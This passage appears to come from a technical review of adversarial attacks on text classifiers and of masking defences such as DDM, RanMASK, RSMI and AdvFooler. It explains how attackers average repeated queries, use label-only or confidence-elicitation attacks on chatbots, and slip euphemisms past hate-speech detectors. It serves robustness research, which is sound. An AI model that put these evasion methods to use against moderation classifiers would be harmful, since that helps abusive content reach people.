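∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

The left side is the gradient the attacker wants, and the right side is an average the attacker can estimate by sampling t. The attacker has to know how the defence draws its random changes, but not which change it will draw next.

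Almost no new defence came with an adaptive test in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* then defeated all thirteen defences it examined from three leading conferences, although almost all had passed some kind of adaptive test. Most were no more robust than an undefended model. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. No single strategy worked on all thirteen defences, so a fixed set of adaptive attacks can't replace analysing each defence.

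ME-Net, one of the thirteen, closely resembles mask-and-refill. It discards random pixels, reconstructs the picture from the rest and classifies the result. Its accuracy was 35% against an attack that used one random set of pixels at each step, and 15% when the attack averaged the gradient over 40 sets. The evaluators then attacked the classifier without the pixel step and could not get its accuracy below 10%. So training on incomplete pictures had made the classifier slightly more robust, but more than half of the 35% came from disrupting the attack.

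Carlini and colleagues conclude that tests with non-adaptive attacks are "of very limited utility", because a defender has to show that no attack would succeed.

### A second discrete domain

Results on images may not carry over to text, because an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount in the direction of the gradient but has to replace a word outright, for example "touching" with "moving". Graph neural networks are a better comparison. They classify the points of a network, such as research papers linked by citations, and the attacker can only add or remove whole links.

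Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022) and found that virtually none had been tested against an adaptive attack. Before running any experiments, they picked seven defences, usually the most cited in each category, and they designed an attack for each. All seven were less robust than reported. Most were at best marginally more robust than an undefended network, and some were less robust.

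One of the seven, Jaccard-GCN, resembles a defence that masks suspicious words. Earlier attacks tended to link points with very different features, so Jaccard-GCN deletes such links before classification. An attacker who knows this searches only among the links that the filter keeps. Mujkanovic and colleagues showed in about half an hour that this worked. They spent three days on another defence, which replaces the network with a simplified version, and reduced its accuracy to 9% in one setting.

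They describe a general weakness in how researchers develop such filters. The developer finds a property that separates malicious links from ordinary ones, often by studying a single attack, and then filters on that property. But the property may be specific to that attack, and malicious links without it may work just as well.

### What adaptation would mean for masking

The rare-word score from FGWS is also based on an observation about standard attacks, which tend to replace common words with rarer ones. An adaptive test would allow only substitutes common enough to escape the masks, and so would measure how much of DDM's gain depends on the attacker's choice of rare words. FGWS already misses most of BAE's attacked texts on MR, even though BAE is not designed to evade it, which hints that the dependence is strong.

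This restriction also leaves the attacker with fewer words to choose from. TextFooler succeeded much less often when Wang, Bao and colleagues required its texts to pass a trained detector. A filter may therefore stop some attacks even when the attacker knows about it.

Defences that measure how much each word influences the label, such as WDR, need a different test. The attacker would search for changes that make the classifier choose the wrong label without triggering the detector. This would show whether an attack can succeed without any single word appearing decisive.

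*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* applies this kind of joint search to a speech-recognition defence, one of thirteen defences it evaluates. The defence transcribes the first part of a recording, compares the result with the start of the full transcript, and flags any mismatch as an attack. Its designers had tried three adaptive attacks of their own. The evaluators searched for recordings that produced both the attacker's chosen words and a matching first part, and succeeded every time. The median change to the sound was 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 without the detector, so the detector made the attack only slightly harder.

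DDM with word counts has no randomness to average out, but its masking rule can still distort a standard attack's estimates of word importance. In the unaltered review "A touching heist film with wonderful acting", DDM masks "heist" and "touching", based on the invented word counts used earlier. TextFooler measures the importance of "touching" by deleting it. The remaining six words still get two masks, and the second now falls on "wonderful", the next rarest word. The positive score drops because "wonderful" is masked, but TextFooler attributes the drop to "touching", which was already masked before the deletion.

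An attacker who knows the rule can work out which words each query hides and account for this. A re-run attack that ignores the rule might fail simply because it ranks the words badly. Even if Yang and colleagues did re-run their attacks against DDM, some of the measured gain could come from this bad ranking.

### More copies made the attack easier

Moon and colleagues tested random masking on its own while developing RSMI. They removed the noise layers and the two-stage vote, trained a model on randomly masked texts, and attacked it while varying the number of masked copies it averages for each answer. They also tested a model that masks the words with the largest gradients, which gives the same masks every time.

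| Masks per copy | Random, 1 copy | Random, 5 copies | Random, 10 copies | Random, 50 copies | Largest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7 | 98.0 | 99.7 | 100 | 96.6 |
| 2 | 76.6 | 90.8 | 93.1 | 96.3 | 83.1 |
| 3 | 70.1 | 86.3 | 90.1 | 92.8 | 90.8 |
| 4 | 65.3 | 78.9 | 79.7 | 82.6 | 81.3 |
| 5 | 68.4 | 86.3 | 90.7 | 96.3 | 80.7 |

*Attack success rate in %.*

In every row, the attack's success rate rose as the classifier averaged more masked copies, from 86.7% to 100% with one mask and from 65.3% to 82.6% with four. Averaging makes the classifier's answers steadier, which should not help the attacker if random masks work by hiding the attacker's words. Moon and colleagues conclude that random masking's robustness comes largely from obfuscating the attack. Averaging fifty copies removes most of the noise that confuses the attacker.

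The defence kept some robustness with four masks and fifty copies, since more than 17% of attacks failed. It did much worse with five masks, and nothing in the experiment explains why.

The last column also shows that RSMI's gradient-guided masking, without noise and repeated sampling, let at least 80% of attacks succeed. TextFooler succeeded against the full defence with BERT only 39% of the time on IMDB and 32% on AG News. This fits the earlier results, in which RSMI's noise and training usually protected the classifier more than its masks did.

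More copies don't always help the attacker. Text Adversarial Purification did far better with ten refilled copies than with one. Similarly, when Hoang and colleagues applied RanMASK's masking to an ordinary BERT and used a single copy per query, accuracy under attack on AG News was 0%.

A likely explanation is that averaging over more copies gives the attacker clearer scores but also prevents accidental errors. When each copy hides or rewrites much of the text, a single copy is often wrong by chance, which is all the attacker needs. When each copy hides only one or two words, such errors are rarer and the clearer scores matter more.

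Accidental errors also inflate the measured success rates of attacks on random defences. Moon and colleagues took attacked texts that had fooled RSMI and classified them again in 1,000 runs. They report that in each run, most of the texts got the correct label. Many of the recorded successes were therefore due to chance, and an attacker with only one chance to submit the final text would do worse than the figures suggest. An adaptive attacker would look for texts that fool the defence in most runs, which the standard attacks don't attempt.

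### Repeating the queries

AdvFooler, a defence by Hoang and colleagues, is explicitly designed to work by confusing the attacker. It adds random noise inside the model at every query and requires no training. In one of their examples, the noise makes "Yesterday" look like the most important word in a news item, when the most important word is actually "Airlines".

Hoang and colleagues show that, for small noise, the measured importance of a word follows a normal distribution centred on its importance without the defence. If ν is the variance of the noise, the variance of the measured importance is

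ν(‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²)

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the correct label's score at the noisy layer, for the full text and for the text without the word. (The printed formula leaves out the squares.) The same result shows how to undo the defence. If the attacker repeats each query n times and averages the scores, the variance is divided by n and the centre stays where it was.

In the first worked example of TextFooler, the positive score was 0.81 without "touching" and 0.93 without "acting". If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 affected each score, the attacker would rank the two words in the wrong order about 20% of the time. Averaging ten queries per word would reduce this to about 0.4%.

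Hoang and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that an attacker who repeats queries would recover roughly the original importance scores, and write that they did not consider such an attacker. However, an appendix to the paper reports a test of this attack, with the standard query limit from the 2021 benchmark and with a limit ten times as high.

| Dataset and attack | Undefended | AdvFooler, standard attack | AdvFooler, repeated queries, standard limit | AdvFooler, repeated queries, 10 × limit |
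|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, TextBugger | 35.2 | 50.1 | 72.2 | 40.5 |
| AG News, TextFooler | 36.8 | 50.1 | 70.2 | 41.0 |
| IMDB, TextBugger | 9.2 | 42.4 | 59.5 | 38.6 |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 11.9 | 49.1 | 59.7 | 41.2 |

*Accuracy under attack with BERT, in %.*

Under the standard query limit, repeating queries weakens the attack because the attacker runs out of queries before finishing the search. With ten times as many queries, AdvFooler's advantage over undefended BERT on AG News shrinks from 13–15 points to about 5. On IMDB, it still leads by 29 points. IMDB reviews have many more words to rank, so a higher limit might reduce that lead further, but Hoang and colleagues did not try one.

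The last row of the table differs from the appendix, which gives AdvFooler's accuracy under the standard TextFooler attack on IMDB as 40.7%. In the main results, 40.7% is the accuracy under BERT-ATTACK, and the accuracy under TextFooler is 49.1%. The appendix figure makes it look as if repeating queries doesn't help the attacker on IMDB, but compared with the correct figure, it lowers accuracy by about 8 points.

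Hoang and colleagues also considered an attacker who has the underlying model and switches the noise off. They attacked it with HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose the word changes that raise the loss most, then ran the finished texts through the defence five times and took the most frequent label. AdvFooler's accuracy on AG News was 48.3% in this test, compared with 60.8% when HotFlip attacked the noisy model and 37.7% for undefended BERT. On IMDB the figures were 77.3%, 84.4% and 59.3%.

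RanMASK did very well in the same test, with 85.3% on AG News and 84.1% on IMDB, but HotFlip had tailored its changes to a model that reads the whole, unmasked text. RanMASK then classified copies with most of the words hidden, so this test has the same weakness as a fixed-text test. An adaptive attack on RanMASK would search for changes that work across many masked copies.

### Votes and averages

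Moon and colleagues averaged RSMI's scores in their main tests because they feared that voting, which hides the model's confidence from the attacker, would "give a false impression" of robustness. An appendix gives the results with voting, and other studies have also compared averaging with voting.

| Defence | Dataset | Averaged scores | Votes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK, original study | AG News | 42.7 | 55.1 | 12.4 |
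| RanMASK, 2021 benchmark | AG News | 37.9 | 47.9 | 10.0 |
| RSMI with BERT | AG News | 63.2 | 85.4 | 22.2 |
| RSMI with RoBERTa | AG News | 74.1 | 86.1 | 12.0 |
| RSMI with BERT | IMDB | 56.4 | 77.2 | 20.8 |
| RSMI with RoBERTa | IMDB | 73.4 | 81.9 | 8.5 |
| MaskPure, winner only | AG News | 53.5 | 84.0 | 30.5 |

*Accuracy under TextFooler, in %.*

The difference ranges from 8.5 to 30.5 points, which is as large as many of the gaps between rival defences. Most of it probably comes from what the attacker can see, since averaging and voting usually choose the same label.

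Hoang and colleagues raise an objection to their own defence, AdvFooler. A classifier that reported the same confidence for every text would stop any attack that relies on scores, but its predictions would be as easy to change as before. They reply that AdvFooler's scores still track its accuracy. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 2.3% with the noise and 3.9% without it on AG News, and 6.9% and 6.3% on IMDB. The scores therefore remain useful to ordinary users, but also to an attacker who averages repeated queries.

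A fair test of voting requires an attack that uses only the classifier's labels. One such attack starts with a heavily altered text that the classifier mislabels, then moves it back towards the original while the label stays wrong. Under this attack, undefended BERT had an accuracy of 58.3%. With AdvFooler, accuracy was 78.8%, 83.3% or 85.7%, depending on the amount of noise.

This gain also comes partly from disrupting the search. Noise sometimes flips the label by chance, so the attack moves too far back and settles on a text that the model usually classifies correctly. Hoang and colleagues found these false successes by classifying each finished text five times. An adaptive attacker could run the same check during the search, but this would take more queries.

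Drawing new random masks for each query also helps an attacker estimate the hidden score, even when the service returns only a label. Suppose each label is based on one randomly masked copy. If an attacker submits a text 100 times and gets "positive" 70 times, they can estimate the score at 70%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Combining many copies in each answer makes this harder, because the label then varies between queries only for texts close to the decision boundary.

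### Untested and broken defences

The direct evidence against masking defences is narrow. Random masking with very few masks gave almost no protection once the model averaged fifty copies, so that version can fairly be called broken. AdvFooler lost most of its advantage on one dataset but kept most of it on the other. Neither result shows that DDM, MaskPure or the full version of RSMI would fail.

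Yang and colleagues report tests of DDM only against standard attacks, so its robustness to an attacker who knows the masking rule is unmeasured. The graph study suggests that a filter based on one visible property may fail quickly. But ME-Net kept some robustness from its training, and DDM could too.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's June 2026 survey, which covers literature up to May, found no published adaptive attack that had broken MaskPure or DiffuseDef, two defences that refill masked words. It lists Text Adversarial Purification, a third such defence, as equally untested. Alotaibi and Ahmed regard this as a gap in the evidence, not as support for the defences. The image defence DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it, was also once unbroken by adaptive attacks. An attack that computed gradients through the whole cleaning process later lowered its accuracy by 20% on one set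 of images and 10% on another. DiffPure kept some of its protection, so MaskPure might also keep some after a successful adaptive attack.

Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the conditions the defender stated. If the defender claims resistance to synonym substitutions in up to 30% of the words, an attack that rewrites the whole text doesn't refute that claim, though it may show that the claim has little practical value.

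Some of their suggested checks would be easy to run on masking defences. Evaluators could fix the random masks and confirm that the attack then succeeds. They could also let the attacker change more and more words. If the classifier's accuracy never falls to the level of guessing, the attack is probably faulty.

DDM's headline figures average its accuracy over four attacks, but an attacker can try all four on the same text and needs only one to work. If each attack fools the model on 15% of texts, the average success rate is 15%, but the attacker's real success rate can range from 15%, if all four succeed on the same texts, to 60%, if each succeeds on different texts. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting a text as safe only if every attack fails on it.

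### What defenders can reply

Defenders may object that a real attacker can't send tens of thousands of queries, as Hoang and colleagues do for AdvFooler. Attacks that repeated their queries succeeded against it only when allowed ten times the standard number, which is up to 104,000 queries for a 208-word review. A service could notice so many near-copies of one text, or refuse to answer them.

The argument fails if the attacker has a copy of the defended model. Judging by the running times Hoang and colleagues report, AdvFooler classifies about 325 IMDB reviews per second, so 104,000 queries would take a little over five minutes. RanMASK is much slower and would take about two hours.

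A query limit that a service enforces is more valuable, but it would also protect an undefended classifier. Without queries, the attacker has to prepare attack texts using another model, and even an undefended BERT can classify most such texts correctly. To show that masking adds protection, a defender would have to compare the masked and unmasked systems under the same limit.

Hiding the scores is also practical. It is easy to do, and Moon and colleagues recommend voting for this reason, though they left it out of their main tests. Many providers want to report confidence scores, however, and Carlini and colleagues warn that label-only attacks are slower but that defences are less likely to block them by accident. Hiding the scores protects a classifier only while attackers are unwilling or unable to make the extra queries these attacks need.

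Some defenders settle for making attacks take more queries. TextFooler needed an average of 439 queries per IMDB review against undefended BERT and 2,759 against AdvFooler. In Moon and colleagues' tests, RSMI raised the number from 440 to 1,651. Whether this deters attackers depends on what they want to do. A spammer who finds one message that gets through can send it to thousands of people, so the search adds almost no work per recipient. Someone who wants to get many different posts past a moderation filter has to repeat the search for each one.

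Defenders can also point out that few attackers will have read the paper describing the defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that non-adaptive attacks are relevant to security, because a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model and the data. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a test with an uninformed attacker can show that a defence stops today's standard attack tools, which may be useful, but it can't support a claim that the defence makes the classifier robust.

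Only a certificate can guarantee robustness to attacks that nobody has designed yet, but RanMASK's certificates cover far fewer word changes than the usual test rules allow. Carlini and colleagues also note that a certificate guarantees nothing about texts for which the defender has not computed one. For attacks that change more words than a certificate covers, and for texts without a certificate, a defender still has to rely on tests.

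## Limits of the gains in language models

Most published results for mask-based defences come from classifiers with 110 to 125 million parameters and from attacks that swap or misspell single words. Developers increasingly classify text by prompting a large language model, and attackers can also rewrite whole phrases.

### Attacks that rewrite phrases

MAYA, a 2021 attack by Chen, Su and Wei, splits a sentence into grammatical phrases and paraphrases them, and also swaps single words. At each step it keeps the version that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label. Hoang and colleagues ran it on AG News against BERT with several defences.

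| Defence | TextFooler | MAYA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 4.8 |
| FreeLB | 49.9 | 7.4 |
| InfoBERT | 47.5 | 9.5 |
| SAFER | 46.7 | 17.0 |
| RanMASK | 54.6 | 19.8 |
| AdvFooler | 50.1 | 21.0 |
| TMD | 51.6 | 28.0 |

*Accuracy under attack in %. TMD moves a text's internal representation towards those of ordinary texts.*

RanMASK's accuracy falls from 54.6% to 19.8%, but the undefended model's accuracy falls almost as much, so RanMASK's gain over no defence shrinks only from 17.8 to 15.0 percentage points.

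The settings for the two attacks may not match. Hoang and colleagues ran TextFooler under the 2021 benchmark's limits, but for MAYA they give neither a limit on changed words nor the number of texts tested. If MAYA could change more of each text, that would explain some of the drop. It is safer to compare defences under the same attack than to compare results across attacks.

Under MAYA, the two defences that work only through training lose most of their benefit. FreeLB's gain, for example, falls from 13.1 points to 2.6. SAFER, RanMASK and AdvFooler, which all use randomness when classifying, keep their gains, but this may not be because they resist paraphrasing. MAYA relies on confidence scores, as TextFooler does, so random scores can mislead it too. In one example from Hoang and colleagues, AdvFooler's noise made MAYA pick the last paraphrase on its list instead of the first.

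Random masking may also hide paraphrases less well than word substitutions, because paraphrases can change more words. If RanMASK keeps four words of a 40-word text and the attacker has changed 12, about 22% of the masked copies contain none of the changed words. If the attacker has changed 20, the share falls to about 5%. A paraphrase can also alter the number of words, which RanMASK's certificate doesn't cover. Yang and colleagues report no tests of DDM against attacks that rewrite phrases or sentences.

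### DDM with Llama and GPT-3.5

Yang and colleagues adapted DDM to two large language models, Llama 3 8B from Meta and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. They used prompts instead of fine-tuning:

1. They picked 1,000 training texts as examples and put masks at the start of each.
2. They drew 100 test texts and altered them with the four standard attacks.
3. They asked the language model to find the words an attacker had probably changed and replace the most suspicious ones with [MASK].
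4. They asked it to label the masked text, with the examples as a guide.

| Dataset | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with DDM | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with DDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 78.4 | 84.4 | 75.1 | 82.3 |
| AG News | 70.9 | 89.9 | 69.4 | 86.7 |
| IMDB | 91.4 | 92.9 | 85.5 | 89.7 |
| MR | 73.8 | 82.5 | 71.7 | 81.1 |

*Accuracy under TextFooler in %.*

With 100 texts, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points. The margin for the difference between two such scores is about 11 points, or somewhat less if both come from the same texts. The six-point gain for GPT-3.5 on SST2 could therefore be chance, but the 19-point gain on AG News is too large for that. DDM also came out ahead in all 32 combinations of model, dataset and attack, which would be unlikely if it had no effect.

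It is unclear how many runs these scores come from, because neither a single run nor an average of five could produce 70.9%. A single run on 100 texts can only give whole percentages, and an average of five runs, which the article describes as its standard procedure, can only give multiples of 0.2.

The article also misstates the average gains for GPT-3.5. It gives 6.0 points for SST2, 6.0 for AG News, 2.1 for IMDB and 0.5 for MR, but these are the gains on SST2 under the four attacks. The correct averages are 3.7 points for SST2, 18.1 for AG News, 2.1 for IMDB and 7.2 for MR, so the article greatly understates the benefit on AG News and MR.

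It is harder to tell how much of the benefit comes from masking. Yang and colleagues don't say whether the models without DDM also received labelled examples. If they didn't, the examples alone could explain much of the gain. In figures that Wang and Lin reproduce from Zhong and colleagues, GPT-3.5's accuracy on unaltered SST2 sentences rose from 92% with no examples to 98% with five. That rise is as large as DDM's gain under TextFooler on the same dataset. Examples could help even more on AG News, where a model has to learn how the dataset separates business news from technology news. GPT-3.5's gains there were similar under all four attacks, between 15.6 and 20.3 points, as one would expect if most of the gain came from the examples.

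The 1,000 examples can't all have fit in one prompt. Llama 3 8B accepts about 8,000 tokens and GPT-3.5 at most about 16,000, while 1,000 SST2 sentences already contain about 19,000 words. The article doesn't report how many examples each prompt included.

It also gives no clean accuracy for either model and doesn't say which model the attacks targeted. Without DDM, GPT-3.5 still classified 91.4% of the altered IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 10.3% for BERT. Yang and colleagues attribute such differences to the larger models' better understanding of context. But if the attacks had targeted BERT, a second BERT trained with a different random seed would also have classified most of the texts correctly.

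### What a blank means to a model that never learned one

BERT has a single token for [MASK], which appears millions of times in its pretraining. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 are pretrained to predict the next token, without words being hidden behind this symbol. Their tokenisers treat "[MASK]" as ordinary text and may split it into a bracket, a word and another bracket. Their training data probably included articles and code about BERT, so they may well treat the symbol as a blank.

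A prompted model may handle the mask differently from BERT, which can learn to ignore it during DDM's fine-tuning. The prompted model's weights don't change, so it has to infer the mask's role from the instructions and examples. It might ignore the mask, predict the missing word, or treat the mask as a sign of censorship. Predicting the word would amount to mask-and-refill inside the model, and the prediction could be wrong.

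The prompted version also lacks DDM's zeroed position embeddings, because developers can't set position embeddings through GPT-3.5's normal interface. Yang and colleagues found that [PAD] and [UNK] work nearly as well as [MASK], but they trained BERT separately with each symbol, so the finding doesn't show how well a symbol works without that training.

Comparing masking with two alternatives would help. One is to delete the suspicious words. The other is to warn the model that someone may have altered the text, then ask for a label directly. If the warning worked as well as masking, the masks would be unnecessary.

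### Size and robustness

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on model size, using fine-tuned classifiers with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Its attacks add a short string of tokens to the end of a text instead of swapping words. The strongest, GCG, uses the model's gradients to choose ten tokens.

On IMDB, the GCG attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and a model with about 12 billion parameters less than 20% of the time. But on a spam dataset, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no difference. High accuracy on clean text did not indicate robustness, since even the smallest model scored at least 98% on the spam dataset.

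Size helped more when Howe and colleagues trained the models on attacked texts. Larger models needed fewer of these texts to reach a given level of robustness, but used more computation. If attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, the attacker gained at every size tested. That advantage shrank as models grew, so the defender might eventually be the one to gain.

These results may not carry over to synonym swaps, since a model that is good at ignoring a strange ending can still misread an unusual synonym. Howe and colleagues mention earlier work in which larger models resisted a substitution-based attack somewhat better.

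Wang and Lin tested word substitution directly in their January 2025 benchmark, though over a narrower range of sizes. They used four models and six datasets, covering sentiment, paraphrases, inference and common-sense questions, and attacked every text in each test set instead of a sample. The benchmark compares seven existing defences with a new one, but none of them uses masks.

| Model | Parameters | No defence | FreeLB | TTSO++ |
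|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 109 million | 6.6 | 8.6 | 43.3 |
| RoBERTa | 124 million | 7.8 | 6.4 | 48.9 |
| DeBERTa | 184 million | 8.6 | 10.3 | 56.1 |
| BGE-M3 | 567 million | 6.6 | 6.4 | 47.6 |

*Accuracy on SST2 under TextFooler in %. TTSO++ is Wang and Lin's own defence.*

Without a defence, BGE-M3 did no better than BERT under TextFooler, although it is newer and five times as large. Under TextBugger, BGE-M3 (38.0%) and DeBERTa (39.7%) did somewhat better than BERT (28.1%).

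TTSO++ had the highest accuracy under attack for all four models in the table, and it lengthened training by only about 10%. During training, it divides the model's raw scores by a "temperature" of about 10 before softmax turns them into probabilities. The temperature varies with the model's uncertainty, but at Wang and Lin's settings it can only range from 10 to 10.35 on a task with two labels, so nearly all of the effect must come from the fixed value of 10.

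This defence may succeed partly by confusing the attacker. Dividing the raw scores by 10 during training tends to make them about ten times as large. If the developer then omits the division when the model is in use, nearly every probability will be close to 0% or 100%, and deleting a word will barely change it. TextFooler then has little to rank words by. Wang and Lin discuss this danger and argue that their method avoids it, but they report no attacks on rescaled scores.

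DDM's 63.3% on SST2 is well above the 43.3% for TTSO++ with BERT. But the two figures are hard to compare, because Wang and Lin ran their attacks against each defended model and Yang and colleagues may not have.

Wang and Lin left out large language models because those they tried were less accurate than small fine-tuned ones. Llama 3 8B, prompted without examples, scored 89.5% on unaltered SST2 sentences and 76.9% on the paraphrase task, compared with 91.5% and 84.4% for BERT. That was a fair reason to leave out models of this size in 2024, but Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 are far behind the best current models. Neither these results nor the DDM experiment shows how well a current model would resist word substitution.

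Large models are still vulnerable. In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) attacked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with synonym swaps, without access to the models' internal scores. They asked the model for several guesses at the label and for its confidence in each, on a scale from "Lowest" to "Highest", and converted the answers into a probability. Their attack tries synonyms for up to five words and keeps those that lower this probability. It succeeded more often, and with fewer queries, than an earlier attack that uses only labels. Hiding the scores therefore gives less protection when the classifier is a chatbot, because the attacker can prompt it for a confidence rating.

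### Detecting harmful posts

People who write hate speech or spread misinformation have a clear motive to evade classifiers. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects published attacks on detectors for such material. In one, look-alike characters lowered a hate-speech detector's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%. In another, synonyms lowered the score of a detector of machine-written text from 99.6% to 51.1%, where guessing would score 50%. Rewriting whole sentences with a language model fooled one hate-speech detector in 90.7% of attempts, but a misinformation detector in only 15.7%.

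Chai and colleagues argue that defences based on rare words can handle misspellings and unusual synonyms but not common synonyms or rewritten sentences. In one of their examples, "I want to kill you" becomes "I would love to send you to heaven today". All nine words in the new sentence are common, but DDM with a 20% budget would still mask two of them. The rarest is probably "heaven", and masking it would help the attacker because it is the word that makes the sentence a threat.

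Another of their examples replaces a derogatory word for women with "knuckleheads". A rare-word score would probably flag the substitute, but masking it would not restore the original word, which was the reason for the "hate" label. It is also debatable whether the altered post still deserves that label.

Masking causes a further problem in detecting harmful content. If it removes all the offensive words from a post, the post looks harmless, which is the result the attacker wants. By contrast, a classifier has some chance of guessing right on a film review with no opinion words left, because the review could be positive or negative. If a slur is rare in the training data, DDM might mask it even in a post that nobody has altered.

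Chai and colleagues propose rewording the text instead of blanking parts of it. Llama generates several rewordings with the same meaning, and the system averages the detector's scores for the original and the rewordings. They report that a fuller version of the method, which combines several detectors, improved accuracy under attack on hate speech, rumours and extremist posts.

The argument assumes that the detector will classify most of the new versions correctly, because it does well on varied texts and an attacker only alters posts it has already caught. But a rewording of the "heaven" sentence might be another euphemism. The approach also has to run a large language model on every post, which removes the speed advantage of a small classifier.

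### When one word carries the label

A defence can mask exactly the words an attacker altered and still leave the classifier with "A [MASK] film with [MASK] acting", which could come from a positive or a negative review.

This sets a ceiling on accuracy that no classifier can exceed using the masked text alone. Suppose a task has two equally common labels, and masking removes all the evidence from a share s of the texts. The classifier can only guess on those, so its accuracy can't be higher than

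1 − s/2

If masking removes all the evidence from 30% of the texts, the ceiling is 85%. Long texts are less likely to lose everything.

Yang and colleagues therefore suggest smaller mask budgets for short texts and larger ones for long texts. But masking the attacker's words requires the opposite, because TextFooler changes a larger share of the words in short texts. A 20% budget gives a 19-word sentence four masks, barely enough to cover the three or four changed words even with a perfect suspicion score. A 5% budget would keep most of the evidence but allow only one mask. In a 215-word review, 5% would cover 11 words, still fewer than the 15 or so that TextFooler typically changes.

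DDM's accuracy under attack changes slowly with the budget, so a single setting can be a workable compromise across a dataset. But it can't help the model classify a sentence correctly if the label depends on the words the attacker replaced. Yang and colleagues also propose starting training with many masks and gradually reducing them. This might make a model better at using weak clues, but it would not restore missing ones.

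RanMASK has a similar trade-off even on AG News, where most texts contain many clues. When Hoang and colleagues reduced its masking rate from 90% to 30%, clean accuracy with BERT recovered from 90.1% to 93.5%, but accuracy under TextFooler fell from 54.6% to 24.1%, below undefended BERT's 36.8%.

The altered text often still contains the evidence for the correct label. Replacing "wonderful" with "wondrous" keeps the praise, and a reader can easily tell that "A moving film with wondrous acting" is positive. The attack works because the classifier handles the less common word badly. A model that handled both words well would label the sentence correctly without any defence, and masking "wondrous" would only remove useful evidence.
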